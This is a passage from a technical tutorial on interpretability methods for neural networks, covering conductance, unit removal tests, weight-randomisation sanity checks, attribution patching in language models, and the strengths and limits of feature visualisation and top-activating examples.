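The first network is another case of saturation, so gradient times activation assigns the unit a contribution of zero. In the second network, the output is zero until y passes 1. At x = 1 + e, the output is e, but the gradient is 1, so gradient times activation gives 1 + e, which is what the output would be if it had risen at the same rate from zero. In the third network, the unit lowers the output by 1, but its internal influence is +1 because the output rises whenever y rises.

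Because conductance satisfies completeness, it must give the right answer whenever a layer has only one unit, so these cases can't show that it divides credit well among several. Leino and colleagues also reject the standard behind the comparison. They distinguish attribution, the amount of the output that belongs to a unit, from influence, how sensitive the output is to that unit. A sensitivity of +1 is correct in the third network, and they see no reason why sensitivities should add up to the change in output. The dispute matters in practice only if someone treats an influence score as a contribution.

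### Removing filters from real networks

If a unit contributed a lot to a score, switching it off should change the score a lot. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested this on an Inception image classifier with 5,484 filters in the layers they studied. For each of 100 ImageNet images, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, switched them off one at a time and recorded the drop in the raw score of the top class. They then ran a similar test on a network that classifies the sentiment of reviews, using 100 sentences and its 256 filters. The correlations between each measure and the drop were:

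| Measure | Image classifier | Sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Activation was almost useless in the image classifier. In the sentiment classifier, internal influence tended to have the wrong sign. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute this to the two factors of the conductance formula that internal influence omits. One of them comes from the numerical values that represent the words, and those values were mostly negative in this network. Sign errors matter here because the filters often have opposite effects on how the same sentence is classified.

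In a second test on the same 100 images, they removed filters in order of conductance until the network changed its prediction. This took 3.7 filters on average, and only three images needed more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for just five images. This is strong evidence that conductance finds filters the network depends on, although they did not also test gradient times activation or randomly chosen filters.

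The third test did not involve removing anything. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose four sets of five ImageNet classes, such as five types of boat or ship, and used 30 images per class to find the filters with the highest average score on each measure. They then trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of those filters alone and tested it on 20 other images per class. Guessing would give an accuracy of 20%. The averages over the four sets were:

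| Measure | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5% | 48.5% | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 62.2% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| Gradient × activation | 56.9% | 76.0% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 86.0% | 87.8% |

Conductance did best at every size, though its lead over gradient times activation shrank from 12 points with 5 filters to about 3 with 20. The test shows that high-conductance filters carry information about the class, but removal tests are still needed to check whether the network uses that information.

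### What removing one unit measures

Gradient times activation beat conductance in both removal tests, but Dhamdhere and colleagues call this an artefact. Switching off unit k measures

g(h) − g(h with h_k set to 0)

while every other unit keeps its actual activation. Gradient times activation is the linear approximation to exactly this difference. Conductance instead averages over a path on which all the units change together, so it measures something else and can disagree with removal even when it is right.

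Two small examples show the difference. In each, two units rise together from 0 to 1, and the score also rises from 0 to 1.

| Score | Conductance of each unit | Gradient × activation of each | Drop when one unit is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ × h₂ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| min(h₁ + h₂, 1) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

In the first network, both units are necessary, so removing either one reduces the score from 1 to 0, and the two drops add up to 2. In the second, either unit is enough, so removing only one has no effect. Gradient times activation matches the removal results exactly in both networks, but in the second it assigns each unit a contribution of zero, even though the score depends entirely on the two units.

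The second network shows how redundancy makes single-unit removal understate contributions. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found what looks like a real case in a photograph of two traffic lights. They ranked units by how much they contributed through the right-hand light, by restricting the pixel sum in the conductance formula to a box around it. After they removed the top 1% of units in one convolutional layer, the network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996, and the pixel attributions moved to the left-hand light. The network apparently had enough evidence without the right-hand light. An analyst who looked only at the confidence would conclude that the removed units had contributed nothing.

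Removing several units at once exposes some redundancy, but the units' contributions may not add up to the change in score, because completeness guarantees the total only for a whole layer. Shrikumar and colleagues tested this on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They took the 10% of units in a layer that differed most from their reference activations, reset them to those activations and compared the change in score with the sum of the units' contributions. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance, 255.3 for gradient times the difference from the reference activation, and 145.7 for DeepLift. DeepLift also ran in 15 seconds, compared with 564 seconds for conductance, but it can give different answers for two networks that compute the same function.

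Removal can also push the network into a state that no real image produces. If a unit for fur is set to zero while the units for ears, snout and paws stay active, later layers receive a combination that did not occur in training. Part of the drop in the score may then come from the unfamiliar combination rather than from the loss of the fur signal. Leino and colleagues designed internal influence to depend only on inputs from the chosen distribution because a network's behaviour on other inputs is unpredictable. Conductance avoids only part of this problem. Every set of activations on its path comes from passing an image through the network, but the dim images near a black reference look unlike anything in the training data.

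The replacement value also matters. Dhamdhere and colleagues switched a filter off by setting its bias (a constant added to its output) to minus infinity. Shrikumar and colleagues used the reference activation, and Lundstrom and colleagues used zero, reasoning that zero after a ReLU means a feature is absent. The last two choices test different things when the reference input itself activates the unit.

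Comparing removal orders is more robust than interpreting a single drop in accuracy. Lundstrom and colleagues removed growing shares of a layer's units in ResNet-152, an image classifier, in descending, ascending and random order of average conductance. In a convolutional layer, accuracy collapsed quickly in descending order and stayed higher in ascending order than in random order. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference. They attributed this to importance being spread evenly over the units in a classifier with 1,000 categories.

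### Randomising the weights

Another check changes the weights instead of the activations. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and recomputed its attribution maps. A map that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned. In the main version of the test, they randomised the top layer first, then worked down until the whole network was random. They also randomised each layer on its own.

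Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. This method computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. The result for integrated gradients depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When signs were included, however, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

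In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. For the network trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, even though the digit's label had been assigned at random.

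The same reasoning applies to hidden units. Randomising only the layers in g leaves the activations h(x) unchanged, so no experiment is needed to show that activation fails as a measure of contribution. The other three measures depend on g.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that explanations should depend on the weights, but they object to using the test to rank methods. One problem is that noise scores well. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps partly with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which contains the factor

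(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. The speckle in gradient maps therefore helps them pass.

A more basic problem is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a patch of smooth lake, the layers above can't either, and a faithful map must leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, retain even more of their original behaviour. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a good explanation should have stayed similar too.

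They also found that guided backpropagation, which failed the randomisation test, beat plain gradients and integrated gradients in a test that covers parts of the image with blurred patches. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes the randomisation test can depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label.

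The result of a randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG16 and compared maps from the SplitLRP method. The similarity was about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures, but between 0.45 and 0.56 on SSIM. The maps were also more stable when the method split the network at a deeper layer.

Researchers have modified the test in response. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists versions that randomise from the bottom up or average the maps over noisy copies of the input. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel by measuring how much more complex the explanation becomes when the network is fully random. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the original test as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative. Given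 the objection about intact lower layers, even "necessary" is too strong when the weights change only slightly, but a method still clearly fails if its map barely changes after every layer is randomised.

### The same calculation in language models

In language models, researchers usually replace an activation with one from another prompt instead of setting it to zero, a method called activation patching. For example, they might take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and a second version with a name swapped. They run the model on both, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure how much the score for "Mary" changes. The copied value is one the component produces on real text, though its combination with the other activations may still be unnatural.

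Let δ be the change that the copy makes to the layer's activations h, which is zero everywhere except at the chosen component. The true effect is

Δ = g(h + δ) − g(h)

Measuring Δ takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass:

Δ̂ = ∇g · δ

This is gradient times activation again, with the change in activation in place of the activation and the second prompt as the reference.

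The same formula works for the latents of a sparse autoencoder. If a latent has the decoder direction d_k, and its activation is a_k on the first prompt and a′_k on the second, its estimated effect is

(a′_k − a_k) × (∇g · d_k)

The SAE's error also contributes ∇g · (e′ − e) to the estimated effect, where e is the error on the first prompt and e′ is the error on the second. If this contribution is large, the latents leave much of the estimated effect unexplained.

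Transcoders can make the calculation exact, but only for a modified version of the model. A transcoder, which is related to the SAE, predicts the output of one of the model's MLP layers (its blocks of ordinary neurons) from that layer's input. If an analyst replaces the MLP layers with transcoders and freezes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for one prompt, the only nonlinear steps left are inside the transcoders. The direct effect of one latent on the input to a later latent is then the earlier latent's activation times the weight connecting the two. This leaves out any effect the earlier latent has by changing the original model's attention weights.

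### Where the linear approximation fails

Attribution patching is accurate only if the score changes almost linearly as the activation changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. One extra backward pass is enough to estimate the first term and correct for it. The size of the error depends heavily on the type of component. In Pythia-410M, a small language model, the median errors relative to the true effect were:

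| Component | Attribution patching | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| MLP neurons, after their activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| MLP neurons, before their activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

Attention heads are the parts of an attention layer that move information between words, and the residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. Zhang and Wang found a similar pattern for the three types they measured in GPT-2 Small, with errors of 5.1% for heads, 32.8% for neurons before the activation function and 42.1% for the residual stream.

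Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component, not from the component's own nonlinearity. This fits the residual stream, which has no nonlinearity of its own, but it fits the neurons poorly. Moving the patch from before a neuron's activation function to after it reduces the error from 35.2% to 4.3%, even though the later layers stay the same, so the neuron's own function seems to cause most of the error. Their main evidence against this is that the function's curvature hardly correlates with the score's. However, the function's effect on the score's curvature also depends on the gradient of the score with respect to the neuron's output, which their comparison leaves out.

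Errors also vary by layer, but the pattern differs between models. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, errors on the name-swap task were concentrated in layers 11 to 15, which contain the heads that matter for the task. In GPT-2, Zhang and Wang measured how quickly the curvature changes along a patch, which limits how well their correction can work. The median fell steadily from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, which is consistent with the response being smoother when fewer layers follow. Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend, only occasional spikes in early layers.

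Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations before each block, had been a leading suspected cause of attribution patching's errors in the residual stream. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this by comparing GPT-2 Small with a version retrained to work without it. Attribution patching was about equally inaccurate in both models across the layers, so other nonlinearities are probably responsible.

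These errors can hide important components. In GPT-2 on the name-swap task, one attention head in layer 4 had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang suggest flagging any component whose correction is more than 0.3 times the size of its original estimate. In Pythia-410M, this rule caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but nearly two thirds of the flagged estimates were not that far off.

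On the name-swap task in Pythia-410M, the correction overshot and raised the average error on the five most important heads from 22% to 47% of the range of true effects. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%. On factual recall, the error remained high even with five steps, at 49% in Llama-3.1-8B compared with 53% for plain attribution patching.

Integrating the gradient while changing only one head should recover the patching effect exactly with enough steps. On the same Pythia task, though, the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. If more steps don't help, something other than the linear approximation must cause much of the remaining discrepancy. The method is also slow. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so 10 steps require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and a single task takes about 25 days on one graphics processor. Changing all the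 heads together takes far less computation but, like conductance, it mixes in the interactions between them.

An alternative is to measure some of the effects exactly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors in the estimates for a single prompt tend to share a sign. They therefore measure a small representative sample of components and add the median error to all the unchecked estimates. They use the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimated effects. With 256 exact measurements per layer, this reduced the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, where 256 measurements cover about 1% of a layer's neurons, the reduction was 14% to 18%.

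The sample needs to be representative. Taking the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead raised the average error in eight of nine settings.

A component's errors also tend to recur from prompt to prompt, so averaging over many prompts doesn't remove them. On fact recall, corrections learned from a separate set of prompts cut the error in the average effects by 75% to 79% in two models. On the name-swap task in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure made the averages 52% worse, probably because the prompts used to measure each component weren't typical. Zhang and colleagues also point out that accurate effects for individual components don't show what happens when several change together.

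## Forming a hypothesis about what a unit detects

The first step in finding out what a unit detects is to guess, usually from its weights, the inputs that activate it most strongly, or an image generated to activate it.

### Looking at the weights

The weights of a first-layer filter line up with the pixels they multiply, so an analyst can display the filter as a small picture. In AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, each of the 64 first-layer filters is an 11×11 grid with separate weights for red, green and blue. In the course handout *Looking at parameters*, Fleuret infers from these pictures that one filter responds to a round green spot on red and another to a diagonal red strip on blue.

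Similar filters appear in many networks. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that the first layer of every vision model the team had examined consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, striped patches that respond to edges at a particular angle. *The Shape of Events* (2026) sorts the 64 first-layer filters of a ResNet-34 into three types by appearance. Two of the types are smooth single-colour gradients, which detect broad lighting, and filters split between two nearly complementary colours, which detect boundaries between differently coloured objects.

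Stanford's course notes *Cs231n Visualizing Convnets* also use filters to judge the network as a whole. Well-trained networks usually have smooth filters, while noisy filters can mean that the network was trained too briefly or with too little regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting). This is plausible because weights start out random, so a filter that training has barely changed still looks noisy.

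Inspecting a filter's weights as an image is much harder in deeper layers. Each of AlexNet's 192 second-layer filters has a separate 5×5 grid for each of the 64 channels below it. The notes describe these grids as still smooth but less interpretable. To understand one filter, an analyst would need to know what all 64 input channels detect and how the filter combines them. InceptionV1's second convolutional layer has 1×1 filters, with a single weight per input channel, so there is no spatial pattern to inspect.

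Depthwise networks are a partial exception, because each of their spatial filters takes input from only one channel and can therefore be shown as one small picture at any depth. *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025) reduces these filters to eight basic patterns, up to a linear shift, and finds that networks restricted to these eight perform about as well. Even so, the pattern shows only what a filter does to its input channel, not what that channel represents.

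### Why a filter can look noisy

Noise in a first-layer filter can also come from the training images. Jorgenson, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Scratching the Surface*, show for several standard networks that the first filters reflect the sharpness, noisiness and colour distribution of the training data. The gradient makes this easy to understand. If a filter w computes z_p = w · x_p on the image patch x_p, then

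∂Loss/∂w = Σ_p (∂Loss/∂z_p) × x_p

Each step of ordinary gradient descent adds a weighted sum of image patches to the filter. If the patches are grainy, some of the grain can end up in the filter, no matter how long training lasts. The same is true in deeper layers, except that the patches come from activation maps instead of photographs.

Preprocessing also affects what filters learn to detect. In *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018), most first-layer filters of an AlexNet trained on raw colour images captured only colour. When the images first went through a Sobel filter, a fixed edge-detection step, the learned filters acted like edge detectors.

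Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, give stronger reasons to doubt the rule. They took the principal components u_i of small image patches, which are patterns ranging from nearly uniform to very fine, and measured how strongly a layer's K filters respond to each:

e_i² = (1/K) Σ_k (w_k · u_i)²

The list of these values is the layer's energy profile. In trained networks, the profile peaked at patterns of medium fineness. On CIFAR-10, the profiles of networks with different random starting weights had a correlation of 0.99.

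This profile can appear even in a network that has learned nothing useful. Chowers and Weiss trained the classifier VGG11 on random labels for three datasets, and the profiles still had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with those from true labels. When they froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the layers above, the performance of deep networks hardly changed.

Their explanation starts from a two-layer linear network, for which they derive the profile after t training steps. Apart from a small term that depends on the starting weights, it is

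e_i = c × |1 − (1 − ηλ_i²)^t| / (η²λ_i)

λ_i measures how strongly pattern i appears in the training patches, η is the learning rate and c is a constant. Early in training, e_i is roughly proportional to λ_i, so the filters mainly reflect the strongest patterns in the images. Noisy images have larger λ_i for fine patterns, so the filters respond more to them. After very long training, e_i approaches c/(η²λ_i), which is largest for the weakest patterns. In photographs, the weakest patterns are the fine ones, so in this simple model longer training makes the filters more sensitive to fine detail, which is the opposite of what the teaching rule suggests.

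The formula also fits real, nonlinear networks, with correlations of about 0.9 or more, although Chowers and Weiss chose t to get the best fit. They also relabelled CIFAR-10 images according to how much of one pattern each contained. The profiles for true and random labels then stopped matching, as the theory predicts. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, likewise attribute a network's sensitivity to certain frequencies to the dominance of those frequencies in natural images.

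The teaching rule still has some use as a warning. Gavrikov (2022) found in *CNN Filter DB* that many publicly available models contain degenerated filters, which make them less robust and harder to adapt to new tasks. InceptionV1's first-layer filters are messier than those of other models, and *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* suggests that the gradient did not reach the early layers very well during training. But an analyst who sees noisy filters should check the training images before concluding that the training went wrong.

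### The inputs that activate a unit most

Analysts usually form a guess about a deeper unit from its top-activating examples. They run the network on a large dataset, sort the inputs by the unit's activation and look for something the top ten or so have in common. This is easy to do at any layer and uses real inputs, but the guess can depend heavily on the dataset.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at which sentences most activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top examples from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top examples from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, while those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. An analyst with only one of these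 datasets would have confidently given the neuron a label that missed the other two patterns.

To see how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing how they had chosen them. The table gives the share of sets in which both annotators found a pattern.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
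| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

Across the four datasets in the study, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. A random direction, which is an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons, looked just as meaningful as a single neuron (second row). A clear pattern among a neuron's top examples is therefore poor evidence that the network uses that neuron to represent the pattern.

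Much of the illusion comes from the geometry of BERT's representations. BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, and a simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from the 768 numbers. The sentences furthest along any direction are often close to each other, so they share a topic even if the direction has nothing to do with it. Similarly, "north" doesn't mean mountains or sea, even though the ten northernmost towns in Italy are Alpine and the ten northernmost in Norway are on the Arctic coast.

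Some of the patterns may also have come from the annotators, who averaged anywhere from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others accounted for 48% of all top activations, but the illusion persisted when the researchers left those sentences out.

Some of BERT's neurons do track something consistent across datasets, but ten extreme sentences are a bad place to look for it. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each dataset into five bands by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each band. For 23% to 30% of the pairs of neuron and word, depending on the dataset, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The trend appeared in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, far more than the tiny fraction expected by chance.

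### Shared backgrounds and weak activations

Top-activating images can mislead even when the dataset is suitable. Images of birds often contain grass, so an analyst may not be able to tell whether a unit responds to the beak or the grass. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* mentions a unit whose activations best matched the concept "cat", but that appeared to detect whiskers pointing left. The images may also share a property that isn't an object, and an analyst looking for an object could then easily settle on a wrong one. In *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, the nine images that most activated filters 119 and 182 in the last convolutional layer seemed to share only background blur and depth of field.

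Top examples also leave out everything that activates the unit less strongly. If a unit is active on 1% of a million images, its top nine are less than 0.1% of the images that activate it.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, found such omissions by pointing a webcam at objects and watching the activation maps of a network similar to AlexNet. The nine training images that most activated one channel in the fifth layer showed dog faces, but the channel also responded to flowers printed on a blanket. Another channel's top nine images all showed human faces, although it responded to cat and lion faces too. The labels "dog face" and "human face" would fit the top nine images but have low recall, meaning that they describe only some of the inputs that activate each channel.

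An analyst can reduce these problems by sampling inputs from the whole range of activations and by using several datasets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. But the analyst still can't use natural images to separate features that always occur together, such as a dog's eyes and the rest of its face.

### Generating an image

Feature visualisation is meant to separate them. Instead of searching a dataset, the analyst searches for an image x that maximises the activation a_k(x) of unit k, minus a penalty R(x) on unnatural images:

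x* = argmax_x (a_k(x) − R(x))

If the unit responds only to eyes, then the optimiser has no reason to draw the rest of the dog. In practice, the program starts from a random image and repeats two steps. It changes the pixels in the direction that raises the activation, then applies an operation r that makes the image a little more regular:

x ← r(x + η × ∂a_k/∂x)

The edge filter described earlier, with weights 1 and −1, shows what r does. Before the ReLU, its gradient is always (1, −1), so without r the left pixel would get brighter and the right one darker forever. If r multiplies every pixel by 0.9, the image keeps the filter's white-to-black pattern, and the regulariser determines its contrast. With η = 0.1 and pixel values centred on zero, the image settles at (0.9, −0.9), because one more step gives 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9 for the left pixel.

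Deep networks need more help. Without regularisation, the images consist largely of extreme pixel values and fine, repetitive texture, which activate the unit strongly but mean little to a person. Yosinski and colleagues used four operations:

- shrinking all pixel values, which prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating
- blurring the image, which removes fine texture
- setting pixels with small values to zero, which clears the background
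- setting pixels that contribute little to the activation to zero, using gradient times pixel value as the estimate of contribution

The researchers tried 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the results and kept four that complemented one another. For the class "gorilla", some settings emphasised fine texture, others broad shapes or sparse outlines. The images therefore reflect both the unit and the researchers' judgement of what looks recognisable. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that the optimiser generally finds only a local maximum, so the images also depend on the starting point. Running the optimiser from several random images can reveal different things the unit responds to.

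The method can nevertheless uncover real features. The images generated for Yosinski and colleagues' dog-face channel partly showed the flowers that were missing from its top nine photographs. In *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022), researchers trained networks on brain images with artificial lesions. From the third layer on, the visualisations clearly showed the lesion patterns, with sharp edges for square lesions and soft edges for lesions that faded gradually.

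### Can people predict activations from these images?

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether feature visualizations help people predict what a unit will do. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square covering a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time.

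Groups of 50 online participants each saw one of four sets of reference images for the unit: nine feature visualisations, nine top-activating photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch. Another group saw no reference images.

Participants who saw feature visualisations were right about 67% of the time. Those who saw the other kinds of reference images scored 66% to 67%, and those who saw none scored 60%. The group without references could do better than chance because some squares cover an obviously important part of the photograph. Always choosing the copy that left the main object more visible gave 63%. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the participants, so careless online workers don't explain the result.

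The visualisations helped a little but showed no advantage over photographs, even though they were supposed to be good at isolating the cause of an activation. The same group had earlier asked people which of two different photographs would activate a unit more. Natural examples helped more than visualisations in that task, and the group replicated the result online.

Results varied a lot from unit to unit. People did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but scored below chance on another. Knowing precisely what a unit detects may also not have helped much, because the squares were large. A 90-pixel square can cover an eye and much of the face around it. Every photograph activated its unit strongly before the researchers covered part of it, so the experiment did not test predictions about images that activate a unit weakly.

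### Comparing visualisations with photographs inside the network

A visualisation might also mislead because the network processes it differently from a photograph. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) checked this on the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit represents one class, so its correct label is known.

Suppose the unit is the one for "cat". At each earlier layer, they compared the activations produced by the cat visualisation with those produced by cat photographs, using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two lists are ordered. They put the result on a scale with two reference points:

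similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis is the correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same class, r_same between two photographs of the same class, and r_diff between photographs of different classes. For a cat visualisation, a score of 1 means it resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 means it resembles them only as much as a photograph of an aeroplane does.

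Averaged over classes, the score was near 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Low scores in the earliest layers alone would not matter much, since a drawing of a cat can have different edges and colours from a photograph and still show a cat. But scores were also low in the middle layers, where researchers had used visualisations to identify detectors for complex patterns and parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

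The result is good evidence that the network processes these visualisations unusually. They could still contain information about the class in those layers, because the score doesn't separate differences in class from the effect of the visualisations' unnatural appearance. Suppose photographs of different classes have a correlation of 0.4, while the cat visualisation has a correlation of 0.4 with cat photographs but only 0.2 with aeroplane photographs. Its score would be 0 even though it resembles cats more than aeroplanes, because its unnatural appearance would have lowered both of its correlations. The check also covers only the class units of one network and one visualisation method. Geirhos and colleagues call passing it a necessary but not sufficient condition for trusting a method.

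They also showed that someone with access to a network can build it so that its visualisations do not match its behaviour on photographs.

### What the maximum leaves open

There is a more general limit, which better optimisation cannot remove. Even a perfect visualisation gives only the input at which a unit's activation is highest, and a function can do almost anything elsewhere. Take two units with a single input between 0 and 1:

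f(x) = x¹⁰, g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰

Both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1. An analyst who visualises both extremes gets identical results for the two units, but they behave very differently in between:

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.056 | 1 |
| g(x) | 0 | 0.944 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1 |

The first unit responds only to inputs very close to the one that activates it most, while the second responds to almost all inputs. At x = 0.5, their activations differ by 0.998, so any single prediction based on the extremes must be wrong by at least 0.499 for one of the units.

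Geirhos and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Someone who knows the minimum and maximum of f, and where they occur, can always predict the halfway value for every input and never be wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

They prove that no other way of using this information can guarantee a smaller error. For any prediction rule and any extremes the visualisations show, some function with those extremes makes the rule wrong by at least that amount on some input. This remains true even if the analyst knows that f is a neural network, that it consists of linear pieces, or that it only ever increases, as both functions above do. A second theorem shows that knowing the extremes isn't even enough to guarantee correctly judging whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

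Linearity doesn't solve the problem unless there is only one input. Consider two linear units that look at two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1:

0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Both functions have their minimum at (0, 0) and their maximum at (1, 1), so their visualisations are a black image and a white one. On the image (1, 0), however, the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1, so the visualisations don't show which pixel matters. A known limit on how steeply the function can change helps with the closer-to-maximum question only if the limit is small.

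These theorems rule out guarantees, but they do not show that visualisations of trained networks usually mislead. An analyst normally has other evidence, such as photographs that produce medium activations. But the argument also applies to top-activating examples, which come from near the maximum too, so by themselves they can't distinguish a unit like f from one like g.

### Matching real images instead of maximising

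Geirhos and colleagues suggest either abandoning maximisation or building networks whose structure makes visualisation more reliable. Recent methods have mostly tried to make the images more natural. MACO, described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), treats an image as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave to keep the result close to natural images, and optimises only the positions of the crests. It still maximises an activation, so the theorems apply to it.

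Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, gave up maximisation. For a hidden unit, their method collects the image patches that activate it most and records the activations they produce in earlier layers. It then generates an image whose activations have a similar distribution in each channel. To compare two distributions, it sorts both lists and matches the values by rank. If a channel has activations (5, 0, 1) on the generated image and (2, 3, 0) on a reference patch, the targets become (3, 0, 2), and the loss is

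((5 − 3)² + (0 − 0)² + (1 − 2)²) / 3 = 5/3

The loss depends on the number of high values, regardless of their position. An image that repeats the same eye fifty times gets a large loss because it has too many high activations in the eye channel. The method also weights each activation by its relevance to the unit, using layer-wise relevance propagation, to exclude the grass behind the bird.

VITAL's images are much easier to recognise than MACO's. Görgün and colleagues generated images for ImageNet classes from the classifier ResNet50 and gave them to CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. CLIP identified the class for 66.6% of VITAL's images, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. ResNet50 recognised 99.9% of VITAL's images but only 29.4% of MACO's, even though MACO optimises its images to raise ResNet50's score for the right class. In a study, 58 participants also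 rated VITAL's images as closer to the class names and to photographs that activate hidden units.

A more recognisable image may not describe the unit more accurately. VITAL should do well on the similarity check partly because it copies activation statistics from real images. It also uses the top-activating patches as references for hidden units, so its results, like the patches, depend on the dataset and reveal little about weaker activations. The relevance weights may remove a misleading background, but they can't restore a flower that never appeared among the references. Participants did not have to predict how a unit would respond to a new image, a task on which earlier visualisations had shown no advantage over photographs.

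### Using the images to explore

Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisation a useful tool for analysing hidden units. They recommend using it to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it, and always together with other evidence such as dataset examples. Some of the method's best-known users describe it similarly. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* compares each visualisation to a variable name in a program, a memorable replacement for the unit's number that doesn't capture everything the unit does.

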